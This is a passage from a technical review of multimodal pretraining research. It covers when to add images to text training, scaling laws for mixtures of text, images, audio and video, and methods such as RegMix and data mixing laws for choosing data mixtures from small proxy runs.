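Keh and colleagues took versions of a language model saved at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its training on 4.3 trillion tokens of text, plus an untrained one. They trained each version on the same 28 billion tokens of text and captioned images, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. Introducing the images at 80% gave the best results on both visual and text tests. Across six visual tests, the 80% version scored an average of 2% higher than the version that had finished its text training before seeing images.

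Timing may not fully explain this result. The model saved at 80% had less text training than the finished one, which makes its lead more impressive, but their learning rates also differed. Training from the 20% to 80% versions continued smoothly from the existing rate, while the finished model's rate had to be re-warmed, which Keh and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the comparison. The experiment also provides little evidence about native training, because the model that started untrained received only 28 billion tokens in total, compared with more than 3.4 trillion for the model saved at 80%.

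They repeated the experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, and the model pretrained with images scored higher on six of seven visual tests. The other model had no images in its pretraining, so the result supports including images but doesn't show when to add them.

*Kimi K2.5* compares three training schedules with the same total amounts of text and visual data. The visual data, 10% of the total, makes up 10% of the mixture throughout training, 20% of the second half, or 50% of the last fifth.

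| Visual data starts | Share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| At 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The earliest start gave the best score in five of the six columns. It scored 4.8 points higher than the latest start in visual reasoning and 4.2 higher in reading text, but less than a point higher in text reasoning and code. In the two later schedules, text performance dipped when visual data was added, then gradually recovered. The report doesn't give the models' size or token budget. With only one result per schedule, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

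Liew and colleagues also fixed the totals at 56 billion tokens, of which about 45% came from captioned images. All their models used the same ready-made image encoder. The table shows the results for the models with 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag is a text test, and MME consists of yes-or-no questions about pictures, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Share of the text seen before images | Image data's share afterwards | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag | MME |
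|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6 | 70.6 |
| One eighth | 48% | 0.960 | 3.036 | 48.0 | 70.6 |
| Half | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 47.0 | 71.2 |
| Three quarters | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7 | 70.9 |
| All | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4 | 68.4 |

Delaying the images lowered the caption loss and raised the text loss. Waiting until three quarters of the text was finished added 0.133 to the text loss, about a third of the reduction the team got by going from 300 million parameters to 1 billion. The text score fell as the text loss rose, but the lower caption loss didn't produce better answers about pictures. MME scores hardly changed until the last schedule, and scores on two other visual tests followed no consistent trend. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend mixing early.

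*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, reaches the same conclusion and reports that it holds for models with 13.5 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. The team found that models introduced to images late relied too much on language patterns, a problem they call "vision laziness". Such a model might answer that a banana is yellow without using the picture.

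The same team found that text also helps vision when the two are mixed from the start. They trained models from scratch on 50 billion tokens of visual data mixed with zero to 200 billion tokens of text. Scores on all four groups of visual tests rose with the amount of text. But adding image-understanding data to a fixed amount of text made text performance slightly worse.

The evidence for mixing early is fairly good, but why it helps is uncertain. When the total amounts of text and images are fixed and the images continue to the end, starting them later also raises their share of the mixture. The models that started images late may have done worse because of that higher share, or because they finished on a mixture with less text. A useful experiment would introduce images at different times but always at a 20% share, then switch to text only when the images run out. That would separate the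 effect of timing from the effect of share and show how much of the lost text ability returns.

### Why order makes forecasting harder

A scaling law that includes only the total amount of each kind of data gives the same prediction for every row of the last table, but the actual text losses range from 3.03 to 5.85. Such a law might work well for shuffled data and still fail when a developer trains in stages. Khandelwal and colleagues saw a sign of this when text loss spiked after they switched to a new mixture partway through training.

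Liew and colleagues deal with this by adding a term for the shift in the data. For text loss, it is

shift = B × kR / (kR + 1 − R) × Φ

where R is the share of captioned images after the switch, and Φ rises from 0 towards 1 as training on the new mixture continues. For their 300-million-parameter model, B is 0.741 and k is 0.105. The rest of the formula depends on the totals, so it is the same for every schedule. The shift comes to about 0.06 when images make up 45% of the data from the start, and about 0.19 when they make up 78% of it later. The formula therefore predicts a difference of 0.13, and the measured difference was 0.12.

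The formula fails when the new data contains no text. It would predict a rise in text loss of about 0.6 over the early mixture, but the actual rise was 2.9, so Liew and colleagues fitted this part of the law only to mixtures with up to 82% captioned images. A forecaster who had tested only moderate mixtures would have had no warning of so large a rise.

The trade-off also changes with model size. Adding images late lowers caption loss, but the reduction shrinks roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so it halves when the model is four times as large. The increase in text loss stays about the same. Tests on small models can therefore make adding images late look better than it would be in a large model.

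Whether a change to the training mix helps or hurts can depend on what the model has already learned. When Keh and colleagues trained the model saved at 80% on 28 billion more tokens, raising the share of captioned images generally improved visual scores until images replaced the text completely. When they started from an untrained model, raising the share worsened both visual and text scores. A forecast based on one starting point would have been wrong for the other, although the untrained model might have benefited from more images if it had been trained for longer.

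Commercial training is also more complicated than a single switch from text to a fixed mixture. For K2.5, Moonshot AI trained an image encoder on about a trillion tokens and joined it to the nearly finished language model. It then trained the two together on 15 trillion mixed tokens, followed by several hundred billion tokens of higher-quality data, including long documents and videos. None of the three schedules compared in *Kimi K2.5* matches this sequence, so the comparison can't show how much the released model lost or gained by learning from text first.

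## Scaling laws for models trained on several kinds of data

The basic scaling law uses the number of parameters N and training tokens D, regardless of whether the tokens represent text or images. Researchers first fitted a separate curve to each kind of data. Later they trained models on mixtures and added terms for the effect of one kind on another. The resulting formulas predict loss fairly well near the scale of the experiments behind them, but they lead to conflicting conclusions about whether to use extra computation for a larger model or more data.

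### Separate curves for images, video and text

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained models on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems, and took their results for ordinary text from earlier work. In nearly every case the loss followed the form

L(x) = E + (x₀/x)^α

where x is the number of parameters or the amount of computation, E is the floor, as in the basic law, and x₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. The text fits had no floor, because even the largest language models were too far from it to show where it lay.

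Each tenfold increase in x removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. For video, the exponent for model size was 0.24, so ten times as many parameters removed about 42% of that loss. For 32-by-32-pixel images it was 0.13, and the same increase removed about 26%.

The coefficients also depended on how the team encoded the data. For the same photographs, the exponent was 0.24 at 8 by 8 pixels and 0.13 at 32 by 32. A scaling law for images therefore applies only to images encoded in the same way.

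The best model size for a given amount of computation grew at a similar rate for every kind of data, roughly as computation to the power 0.7. This implies that most of any extra computation should go into larger models. But the exponent for text, 0.73, came from the 2020 scaling laws, and Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected it to about 0.5, so the exponents for images and video may be too high as well.

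Henighan and colleagues also found an early sign that loss can understate progress. When they fine-tuned their image models to classify photographs, larger models did better, even at sizes where the loss on generating images was already close to its minimum.

### Cooperation and competition between two modalities

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied how two kinds of data affect each other. They ran over 250 experiments on text, code, images, captioned images, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of characters. They fitted the basic law to each of these separately, then trained models on seven pairs, taking half the tokens from each member of the pair. Their formula for a pair is

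L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − S + A/N^a + B/(D₁ + D₂)^b

The first term is the average loss of two separate models, each with N parameters and trained on one of the two kinds of data. S is the largest reduction in loss possible from the information the two kinds share. The last two terms are the increase in loss from competition between the two kinds, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. Each pair of kinds has its own values of S, A, B, a and b.

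The competition barrier is the scale at which the benefit equals the cost:

S = A/N^a + B/(D₁ + D₂)^b

Suppose that S is 0.10 and the two penalties add up to 0.15 in a small model. The mixed model's loss is then 0.05 above the average loss of the separate models. If a larger model and more data reduce the sum of the penalties to 0.08, the mixed model's loss is 0.02 below that average, and it has crossed the barrier.

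For speech and text, the formula predicted that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion training tokens. The largest model used to fit the formulas for pairs of data types had only 6.7 billion parameters. The team then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier as predicted.

The forecast was impressive, but it was tested only once, on one pair of modalities. The barrier is also based on average loss, so a model can cross it while getting worse at one of the two modalities. Crossing it is still a strict test, because the two separate models together have twice as many parameters as the mixed one.

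S can't be a true limit for unrelated collections of data. With unlimited data and parameters, two separate models would each reach the lowest possible loss, so training one model on both collections could not reduce it further. Paired data could give a permanent benefit, because an image can make its own caption easier to predict, but the speech and text in the test were unpaired.

The average loss also hid uneven progress during training. It fell smoothly in these experiments, but in one run, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text had a speech loss that stayed flat for about 15,000 steps. Such pauses became rarer as models grew.

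### A law for text, images and audio

The pair formula covers only equal shares and gives one average loss. Khandelwal and colleagues wanted a law that would work for any shares of text, images and audio and predict the loss on each. For one target modality, their law is

L = E + A / [N × exp(c(1 − h))]^α + B / [U × φ(r) × exp(Σ vₖhₖ)]^β

Here h is the target's share of the training tokens, U is the number of distinct target tokens, and r is the number of times the model trains on them. For every other modality k, hₖ is its share of the training tokens and vₖ is its effect on the target. If the training data contains only the target and repeats nothing, the formula reduces to the basic law.

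The additions turn N and D into effective amounts, the parameters and data that the target seems to have once it shares the model. The exponentials keep both amounts positive, whereas subtracting some text tokens for each image token could leave a scarce modality with a negative amount of data.

The team fitted the law to 268 training runs, which took about 300,000 hours on Nvidia GH200 chips. These runs used mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens.

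| Coefficient | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.91 | 5.67 | 4.36 |
| Exponent for model size, α | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Capacity sharing, c | −0.46 | −0.85 | −1.87 |
| Transfer from text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Transfer from images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Transfer from audio | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |
| Repetition scale, R | – | 1.00 | 1.76 |

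### Sharing the model's parameters

The coefficient c measures how much of the model's capacity a modality loses to the others. If a modality has 10% of the tokens, the others have 90%, and its effective number of parameters is N × exp(0.9c):

- text: N × exp(0.9 × −0.46) = 0.66N
- images: N × exp(0.9 × −0.85) = 0.47N
- audio: N × exp(0.9 × −1.87) = 0.19N

A model with 10 billion parameters therefore has the loss on audio that one would expect from a model with 1.9 billion. The effect on the loss is smaller than the drop in effective size, because the law raises effective size to a small power. The part of the loss that depends on model size rises by about 15% for text, 54% for images and 73% for audio, and this part contributes less to the loss as models grow.

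In the mixture-of-experts models that Khandelwal and colleagues trained, text, images and audio went to almost exactly the same experts in the same proportions, so the models did not avoid this problem by giving each modality its own experts. By contrast, Tong and colleagues trained a model with 256 small experts, most of which came to specialise in text. The models used to fit the law had only 16 larger experts, so the values of c may not apply to models with many small ones.

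### Transfer between modalities

The coefficient v measures how much data of one kind adds to or takes away from the effective data of another. Suppose a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens. Images then make up 9.1% of the mixture, and the effective amount of text is

1 trillion × exp(−0.558 × 0.0909) = 950.5 billion

The images cancel the benefit of about 49.5 billion text tokens, or roughly half a text token for each image token. Khandelwal and colleagues give 50.7 billion, using a simpler approximation. The capacity term reduces performance further, by as much as removing about 4% of the model's parameters would.

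The effect is less certain than this example suggests. When the team refitted the law without their largest models, the transfer from images to text weakened from −0.56 to −0.28, which would cancel only 25 billion tokens. With only the two smallest sizes, it was −0.04, which would cancel about 3 billion. In both refits, the capacity coefficient for text became more negative, going from −0.46 to around −0.7. The two terms describe similar harm, and the data cannot separate them well.

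Removing all the transfer coefficients left the law's average error on the fitted runs unchanged, although the worst error rose from 2.2% to 2.6%. Removing capacity sharing increased the average error by 38%. These results are good evidence that modalities interfere with each other, but weaker evidence of how much each one interferes with each of the others.

The benefits from audio are too uncertain to rely on because their estimated errors are larger than the coefficients. The team treat audio as having no effect on text or images.

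The single figure for text's effect on images also combines two opposite results. The image data consists of captioned pictures, half with the caption first and half with the picture first. When the team fitted the halves separately, text helped the model predict a caption from a picture (+0.40) but interfered with predicting a picture from a caption (−0.72).

### Repeated data

A developer with too few images or recordings can train on them several times. The function φ(r) gives the value of r passes, measured in passes over fresh data:

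φ(r) = 1 + R × [1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R)]

Each repeated pass over the same data is worth less than the one before. For images, the second pass is worth 63% as much as a pass over the same number of new images, the third 23% and the fifth 3%. No amount of repetition makes a set of images worth more than twice as many images seen once. For audio, the limit is 2.76 times as many.

Five passes over 5 billion image tokens are therefore worth about 9.9 billion fresh tokens, although they take as much computation as 25 billion. Earlier work found that language models could be trained on the same text up to four times with little loss of value. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because they used mixture-of-experts models, which also overfit repeated text more quickly. Repetition is the best-supported of the three additions, as removing it raised the average error by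 49%.

### How well the law predicts loss

The team tested the law on three runs that they had not used for fitting. In one, they trained a larger model, with 12.6 billion parameters, from scratch on 200 billion tokens. In the other two, they continued training a text-only model on different mixtures. Eight of the nine predicted losses were within 2.6% of the true value, and five were within 1.1%.

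The ninth was the text loss of a model that switched from pure text to a mixture with only 20% text. The law predicted 2.597 and the actual loss was 2.784, an error of 6.7%. The team expect that longer training would have narrowed the gap, but did not test this.

For the new model trained from scratch, the law predicted a text loss of 2.487, and the actual loss was 2.426. The error is only 2.5%, but that difference of 0.061 is most of the improvement that the basic law predicts from doubling the size of a model with a billion parameters. Researchers can use the law to rule out a serious mistake in planning a mixture, but not to choose reliably between two good mixtures.

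The reported correlation of 0.999 between predicted and actual losses adds little evidence that the predictions are accurate, because text, audio and image losses lie far apart, at roughly 2.6, 5.2 and 6.4. Guessing each modality's average every time would give a correlation of 0.997.

More convincingly, predictions improved as the team fitted the law to more model sizes. The worst error in predicting the 8.3-billion-parameter models was 8.3% when the team used only models with 457 million and 875 million parameters, and fell to 2.5% when they used all five smaller sizes.

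### Larger models or more data

Scaling laws also tell developers how to divide extra computation between model size and data. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D. For a law with the terms A/N^α and B/D^β, the loss is lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, a small shift from parameters to tokens, or the reverse, no longer helps. It follows that the best model size grows as computation to the power a, and the best number of tokens as computation to the power b, where

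a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β)

If a is 0.5, model size and the number of training tokens should grow at the same rate. If a is higher, more of the extra computation should go into model size. The studies report different exponents. The last column shows how much model size and tokens should each grow when computation increases tenfold.

| Study and type of loss | a (model size) | b (tokens) | Growth of model / tokens |
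|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues, video | 0.71 | 0.29 | 5.1 / 1.9 |
| Tong and colleagues, text, dense model | 0.47 | 0.53 | 3.0 / 3.4 |
| Tong and colleagues, images, dense model | 0.37 | 0.63 | 2.3 / 4.3 |
| Tong and colleagues, text, mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.59 | 2.6 / 3.9 |
| Tong and colleagues, images, mixture of experts | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.3 / 4.4 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
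| Khandelwal and colleagues, images | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2 / 3.2 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, audio | 0.62 | 0.38 | 4.2 / 2.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, text | 0.65 | 0.35 | 4.5 / 2.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, text accompanying images | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 4.2 to 4.9 / 2.1 to 2.4 |

In the dense models of Tong and colleagues, the best number of image tokens grows as N^(0.63/0.37), or N^1.70, where N is the number of parameters. The best number of text tokens grows as N^(0.53/0.47), or N^1.13, so the best ratio of image tokens to text tokens grows as N^0.57. That ratio is 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and 51 times as high at a trillion. A developer would have to train a very large model on too few images or on far more text than it needs.

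The gap is smaller in their mixture-of-experts models, where the same calculation gives about N^0.34. At that rate, images become about five times as demanding at 100 billion parameters and about ten times as demanding at a trillion.

These multiples are very sensitive to small differences in the exponents. If the dense models' exponent for images were 0.40 instead of 0.37, the factor of 14 would fall to about 5.5. According to Khandelwal and colleagues' figures, the data needed for text and for images grows at the same rate, so the gap does not widen. For both of their objectives, Wu and colleagues recommend using most of the extra computation for larger models.

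### Why the exponents disagree

The three 2026 studies all report exponents for visual data, but for different kinds of loss. Tong and colleagues measured the error in removing noise from an encoded picture. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the error in predicting both the pieces of a picture and the words of its caption. Wu and colleagues counted only the error on words, so their models never had to predict a picture. A model may well need more examples to learn to produce pictures than to learn to use them to predict words.

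Minor changes to the training objective seem to have little effect on the scaling exponents. Aghajanyan and colleagues compared ordinary next-token prediction with a version in which the model also fills in missing passages, and no exponent changed by more than 0.01. But both versions predict tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they differ much less than predicting words differs from removing noise.

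How images are cut up has a larger effect. In the 2020 experiments by Henighan and colleagues, the exponent for the best model size ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 for the same photographs, depending on resolution and encoding. In the 2026 studies, one team encoded each picture with an existing network trained on images and text, another matched pieces of each picture to entries in a vocabulary, and the third fed in the pieces almost unprocessed.

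Architecture also matters, since Tong and colleagues' text exponent fell from 0.47 to 0.41 when they switched from dense to mixture-of-experts models. But it can't be the main explanation, because the other two teams also used mixture-of-experts models and found higher text exponents, 0.50 and 0.65.

Even the size of a model has no agreed definition. Khandelwal and colleagues count every parameter, including the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors). Wu and colleagues leave the embeddings out and count only the parameters active for each token. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) measures size by computation per token.

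Counting embeddings as parameters affects the exponents because embeddings make up 45% of the smallest model of Khandelwal and colleagues but only 13% of the largest. Their models span an 18-fold range of sizes with embeddings and a 28-fold range without them. Spreading the same fall in loss over the wider range would raise their text exponent a from 0.50 to about 0.54.

The fitting methods differ too. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted one formula to all their runs and calculated the exponents from it. The other two teams chose several fixed amounts of computation, found the model size with the lowest loss at each, and drew a line through the results.

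Wu and colleagues took these losses from partway through their training runs. The learning rate was still rising during the first 2,000 steps, or about 17 billion tokens. At small compute budgets, this could favour small models, which process more tokens for the same computation, and so make the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it really does. A second method gave similar exponents, but it used the same runs and would share the problem.

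Random error could explain much of the disagreement about images. Khandelwal and colleagues give their image exponent α as 0.50 in one table and 0.57 in others, and 0.57 would make *a* about 0.47. When they fitted the law to different ranges of model sizes, α varied from 0.33 to 1.10. Together with the matching values of β, these fits imply values of *a* from 0.38 to 0.69, which covers nearly the whole range of disagreement among the three studies. Estimates for audio also differ, since they found 0.62 and an earlier study they cite found 0.37.

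A developer shouldn't copy an exponent from a study with a different tokenizer, objective or type of model. The finding that images need more data than text is plausible for models that generate pictures, but it hasn't been shown to hold for visual data in general.

### Whether images harm text

Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that images interfere with learning text, while Tong and colleagues report that visual data hardly affects it. Much of this apparent conflict comes from what each team kept constant.

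In their main runs on text and images, Khandelwal and colleagues fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so every image token replaced a text token. Tong and colleagues kept 520 billion tokens of text and added the same amount of visual data. The Khandelwal runs show the effect of adding visual data when the total amount of training is fixed, whereas the Tong experiment shows the effect when a developer can increase it.

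The law can separate the effect of replacing text with images from the effect of interference between them. If a developer has a budget of 1.1 trillion tokens and uses 100 billion of them for images, 100 billion fewer are left for text. Interference has the same effect as removing about 50 billion more text tokens. Two thirds of the total loss is therefore due to replacement, which doesn't depend on how images and text affect each other inside the model.

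The estimate of interference is indirect, however. The ideal comparison for a model trained on 75 billion text tokens and 25 billion image tokens is a model trained on the same 75 billion text tokens alone. The team trained text-only models on 10, 20, 40 and 100 billion tokens, so it has to use the scaling law to estimate the result at 75 billion.

Interference of this size would also be hard to notice when the amount of text is fixed. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion text tokens, the basic law gives a size term of 0.160 and a data term of 0.085. Adding 100 billion image tokens raises these by about 1.4% and 1.7%, which increases the text loss by 0.004. This figure is rough because it combines coefficients from two studies, but it is smaller than the variation between random seeds, which was 0.3% of the loss. Two teams could therefore reasonably disagree about whether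 the image data had any effect.

Captions may explain some of the rest. The law was fitted to models whose image data all came with captions, and captions also harmed text prediction in Tong and colleagues' experiments. The separate text and image layers in their models may have helped too.

The studies disagree more seriously about how text affects image generation. Tong and colleagues found that adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved image generation, whereas according to the law, text interferes with it. Both estimates here concern text added to the same images, so replacement can't explain the disagreement. The separate layers might explain it, or the encoder, which had already learned to connect pictures with words.

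Wu and colleagues express the cost to text as extra computation. They fitted the text loss for each mixture with

L = E + (K/C)^β

where C is the computation spent on text tokens and K depends on the mixture. To match the loss of a text-only model, a mixed model needs a fraction Γ of the text-only model's computation for its text, where Γ is the mixed model's K divided by the text-only model's. If r is the number of multimodal tokens per text token, the total is (1 + r) × Γ times the computation of the text-only model.

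| Multimodal tokens per text token, r | Computation on text, Γ | Total computation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 104.7% |
| 0.2 | 91.5% | 109.8% |
| 0.3 | 89.9% | 116.9% |

The mixed models needed 5% to 10% less computation on text tokens than text-only models to reach the same text loss, so the multimodal data helped them learn text. But they needed more computation in total, so adding that data was an inefficient way to lower text loss.

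The multimodal data also contained captions and articles, so the help may have come from that text rather than from the images. *More Than Seeing* (2026) can separate the effect of the images from that of the text because it compares the loss on text tokens when training with the images present and with them blanked out.

Wu and colleagues also assumed that E and β are the same for every mixture. This makes the percentages identical at every scale, so a developer can't use their experiments to predict whether the penalty would grow or shrink in a much larger model.

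### What the laws leave out

None of these laws covers the whole sequence from text to video. The law of Khandelwal and colleagues doesn't include source code as a separate modality. Code made up 10% of their text in every run, so the law can't predict the effect of raising that share to 25%. Aghajanyan and colleagues did treat code separately, but only in mixtures where it made up half the tokens.

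These laws also do not account for the order of training, which may be why the prediction failed for the model that switched abruptly from text to a mixture.

The largest gap in these studies is long video. Khandelwal and colleagues leave it to future work, and Tong and colleagues estimated their visual exponents from the loss on still images. Only Henighan and colleagues fitted a curve to video. They trained on about 100 hours of it, without text, in clips of 16 frames shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. By comparison, V-JEPA 2 was trained on over a million hours of video.

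The video clips used by Henighan and colleagues had 16 frames of 256 tokens each, or 4,096 tokens in total. An hour of video at one frame per second comes to more than 900,000 tokens. A scaling law for short clips may not hold at such lengths, because a model predicts a frame better when it has more earlier frames to work from. The researchers found that the loss on each frame fell steadily through their clips, but they could not measure what happens after the sixteenth frame.

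Long video also complicates the idea of repetition. The function φ(r) counts exact repeats of the same data, but an hour of film from a fixed camera contains thousands of nearly identical frames. A formula that counts them all as fresh tokens would probably overestimate what a model can learn from them.

Researchers already apply these laws far outside the range they tested. Khandelwal and colleagues use theirs to plan a model with 120 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, 14 times the largest model and 100 times the most data used in fitting. They assume a developer who has 15 trillion unique text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and 500 billion audio tokens, and who cares equally about all three losses. By their law, the developer should use only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens, and repeat the images 2.6 times and the audio 5.3 times.

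That advice goes against the team's rule that more than two passes are rarely worthwhile. Under the law, extra passes are worthwhile here because the developer has no more audio and values a small gain in audio as much as an equal gain in text. A developer who cared mainly about text would get a very different answer from the same coefficients.

The team present their work as a method for fitting such laws rather than a universal recipe. That caution is needed because current models can be far larger than those used to fit the law. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the largest of those models, and trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 300 times the most data used for any of them. When extrapolating this far, small differences in the exponent lead to large differences in the recommended model size. For a thousandfold increase in computation, an exponent of 0.37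 calls for a model 13 times larger, 0.50 for one 32 times larger, and 0.62 for one 72 times larger.

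## Predicting a new mixture from small training runs

Khandelwal and colleagues needed 268 training runs to fit their law for text, images and audio. A developer planning a single model usually has a narrower question, which is what shares of the available data will work best in it. Training a full-size model on every candidate mixture would cost far too much, so developers rely on proxy runs, which are small, cheap training runs used to predict the result of a large one. The usual procedure has four steps:

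1. Train small models on several mixtures of the same sources.
2. Fit a formula that gives the loss on each kind of data from the shares in the mixture.
3. Decide how much each loss matters, and solve for the shares that make the weighted total lowest.
4. Train the large model on those shares.

An early method, *DoReMi*, used a proxy model with 280 million parameters to set the data mixture for a model with 8 billion. Methods that use small proxy runs often predict loss well for mixtures of the sources in those runs. They are less reliable for choosing between similar mixtures, and they can't predict the effect of a source missing from the runs.

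### The exponential mixing law

A common formula for the second step comes from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*. For a mixture of M sources, the loss on source i is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

where r₁ to rₘ are the shares of the sources. Each coefficient t gives the effect of one source on the loss, and a negative value means that the source lowers it. The constant c is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k sets the size of the rest.

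The team first trained models on five mixtures of GitHub code and web text, with code making up 25% to 75% of each. After they subtracted a constant from the loss, its logarithm fell in a straight line as a source's share rose. They rejected a power law because it would give an infinite loss at a share of zero. Real models have a finite loss there because they learn something about each source from the others.

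The formula was fitted to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text, then tested on eight more. The average error was 0.037 for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web text. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105.

The formula applies to one model size and one amount of training. To reach a larger scale, Ye and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, using 30 billion tokens per run. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, then fitted the mixing law to these predicted losses. A model trained on the resulting mixture reached the same loss as one trained on the standard mixture in 73% as many steps.

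They also applied the law to continual pretraining. They trained a small language model further on a mix of Python code and its original data, and correctly predicted how much code the mix could contain before the model's loss on the original data rose.

### A worked example with text and code

Suppose proxy runs on ordinary text and code gave the two laws below, where r is the share of code. The coefficients are invented for illustration. The share of text is 1 − r, so the exponents can be written using only r.

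text loss = 2.20 + 0.30 × exp(r)

code loss = 0.80 + 1.20 × exp(−4r)

More code raises the text loss slowly and lowers the code loss quickly at first. If the developer gives text a weight of 80% and code a weight of 20%, the best share is the point where a little more code does as much harm as good:

0.8 × 0.30 × exp(r) = 0.2 × 1.20 × 4 × exp(−4r)

This simplifies to exp(5r) = 4, so r = ln(4)/5, or about 0.28. With equal weights, exp(5r) = 16 and the best share is about 0.55.

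| Code share | Text loss | Code loss | Weighted 80/20 | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.500 | 2.000 | 2.400 | 2.250 |
| 28% | 2.597 | 1.192 | 2.316 | 1.894 |
| 55% | 2.720 | 0.933 | 2.363 | 1.826 |
| 100% | 3.015 | 0.822 | 2.577 | 1.919 |

The best share of code doubles when the weights change, even though the fitted laws stay the same. The weights depend on what the developer wants from the model, so no fitted formula can supply them.

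The minimum is also very flat. With the 80/20 weights, any code share from about 19% to 37% gives a loss within 0.007 of the best. A different random seed could change the loss by that much, so a developer should treat the best code share as roughly a fifth to a third rather than 28%.

### Regression on hundreds of tiny models

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed formula with general-purpose regression. The team trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each, every one on a different mixture of 17 text sources. They then fitted a large set of small decision trees to predict the loss on web text from each source's share of the mixture. The trees can score a million hypothetical mixtures in under ten seconds, and the team averaged the 100 best to get the final mixture. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the computation needed to train one model with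 1 billion parameters.

The method assumes that if one mixture beats another in tiny models, it will also do so in large ones. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. They tested it on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 times as much data as a tiny model, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and actual rankings. Linear regression reached only 0.88.

Ye and colleagues, however, found that the ranking of mixtures changed with model size and the amount of training, so they extrapolated each mixture separately. The two findings are compatible. Liu and colleagues drew their mixtures from a very wide range, so many of the differences were probably large and easy to rank. Even with a correlation of 0.97, the ranking could still be wrong among the few best mixtures, which are the ones the developer has to choose between.

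The benefit on actual tests was modest. Across 14 tests, a model trained on the RegMix mixture averaged 47.3%, compared with 45.1% for a mixture that people had chosen. But a model trained only on web text scored 46.8%, so using web text alone gave about three quarters of the gain.

In *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues improved on regressions that use only each source's share of the mixture. They approximated each mixture by combining models trained on separate sources, and gave the resulting loss estimates to the regression as extra inputs. They tested this on models with up to 10 billion parameters. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces another formula for choosing mixtures. In all four of the paper's comparisons, its mixtures gave a lower loss than those from RegMix or the exponential law.

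### One formula for size, data and mixture

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, tested the idea beyond text. They added the mixture to the basic scaling law:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖhₖ^γₖ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h₁ to hₖ are the shares of the k sources, and each source's C and γ describe how much it lowers the loss on the target data. In this "additive" law, the shares don't affect the terms for model size and data, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In a second, "joint" law, A and B also depend on the shares, so the best mixture can change as the model grows.

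The team fitted both laws to small models and used them to predict the losses of larger models trained on new mixtures. They trained the multimodal models on text, captioned images and illustrated documents, and the vision models on four collections of captioned images.

| Models | Parameters in fitting runs | Largest model tested | Average error, additive / joint | Range across sources, additive law |
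|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.4 to 1.4 billion | 7 billion | 1.39% / 1.30% | 0.31% to 4.45% |
| Multimodal | 0.1 to 0.9 billion | 8 billion | 0.62% / 0.58% | 0.44% to 0.95% |
| Vision | 0.09 to 0.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.55% / 2.21% | 0.79% to 6.19% |

The multimodal result is encouraging. Those laws covered only three sources and predicted every loss to within 1%. The larger errors came from Wikipedia among the text sources and from machine-written captions among the vision sources. On a loss of 2.5, an error of 1.39% is 0.035, nearly half the predicted gain from doubling the size of a billion-parameter model. An error that is the same for every mixture doesn't change how the mixtures rank, but the averages don't show how much of the error is shared in this way.

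Shukor and colleagues then trained four 7-billion-parameter language models on 150 billion tokens each. One used the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on a small, high-quality collection of instructions and answers. It scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 30% for the model trained on equal shares and 25% for the one trained on the standard mixture. On several other tests, including PIQA and WinoGrande, the four models scored within one percentage point of each other.

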